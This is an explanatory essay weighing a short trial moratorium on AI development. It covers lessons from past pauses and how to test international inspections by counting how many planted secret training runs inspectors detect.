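Some supporters want a short pause soon because it would teach governments and companies how to run a longer one later. They argue that stopping takes time and that nobody should try it for the first time in an emergency. A successful pause would also show the public that AI development can be paused.

Critics of an early pause cite the Covid-19 pandemic. Scientists learned a great deal from it, but many people came to resent the restrictions and might resist them more strongly next time. An early AI pause that seemed to achieve nothing, or that let a rival catch up, could likewise make people more resistant to a later one. Experience from biology doesn't settle the argument. Different people ran the influenza pause of 2012 and the gain-of-function pause of 2014, for different reasons, so nobody can say how much the organisers of the second had learned from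 the first.

A single American order was enough to take Fable 5 offline, so governments may need little practice at the crudest kind of shutdown. But they have no comparable experience of checking that laboratories in several countries have stopped training, so they would learn the most from a trial run that included foreign inspections.

The organisers could measure those inspections directly by recording how long each company took to stop and what share of its chips the inspectors could account for. They could also arrange some secret, harmless training runs and count how many the inspectors found. If the inspectors found 18 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 68 to 99 per cent. This test needs no comparison group, because the organisers know how many runs they arranged. The estimate would probably be too high, because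 real violators might hide their runs better.

A one-month trial could therefore test the mechanisms of a moratorium fairly well. It would be too short to show how much a longer one would slow progress or improve safety, and the organisers should say so before it starts. Otherwise, if the trial produced no visible benefit or harm, critics could call it a failure and supporters could claim it proved that pausing does little harm.
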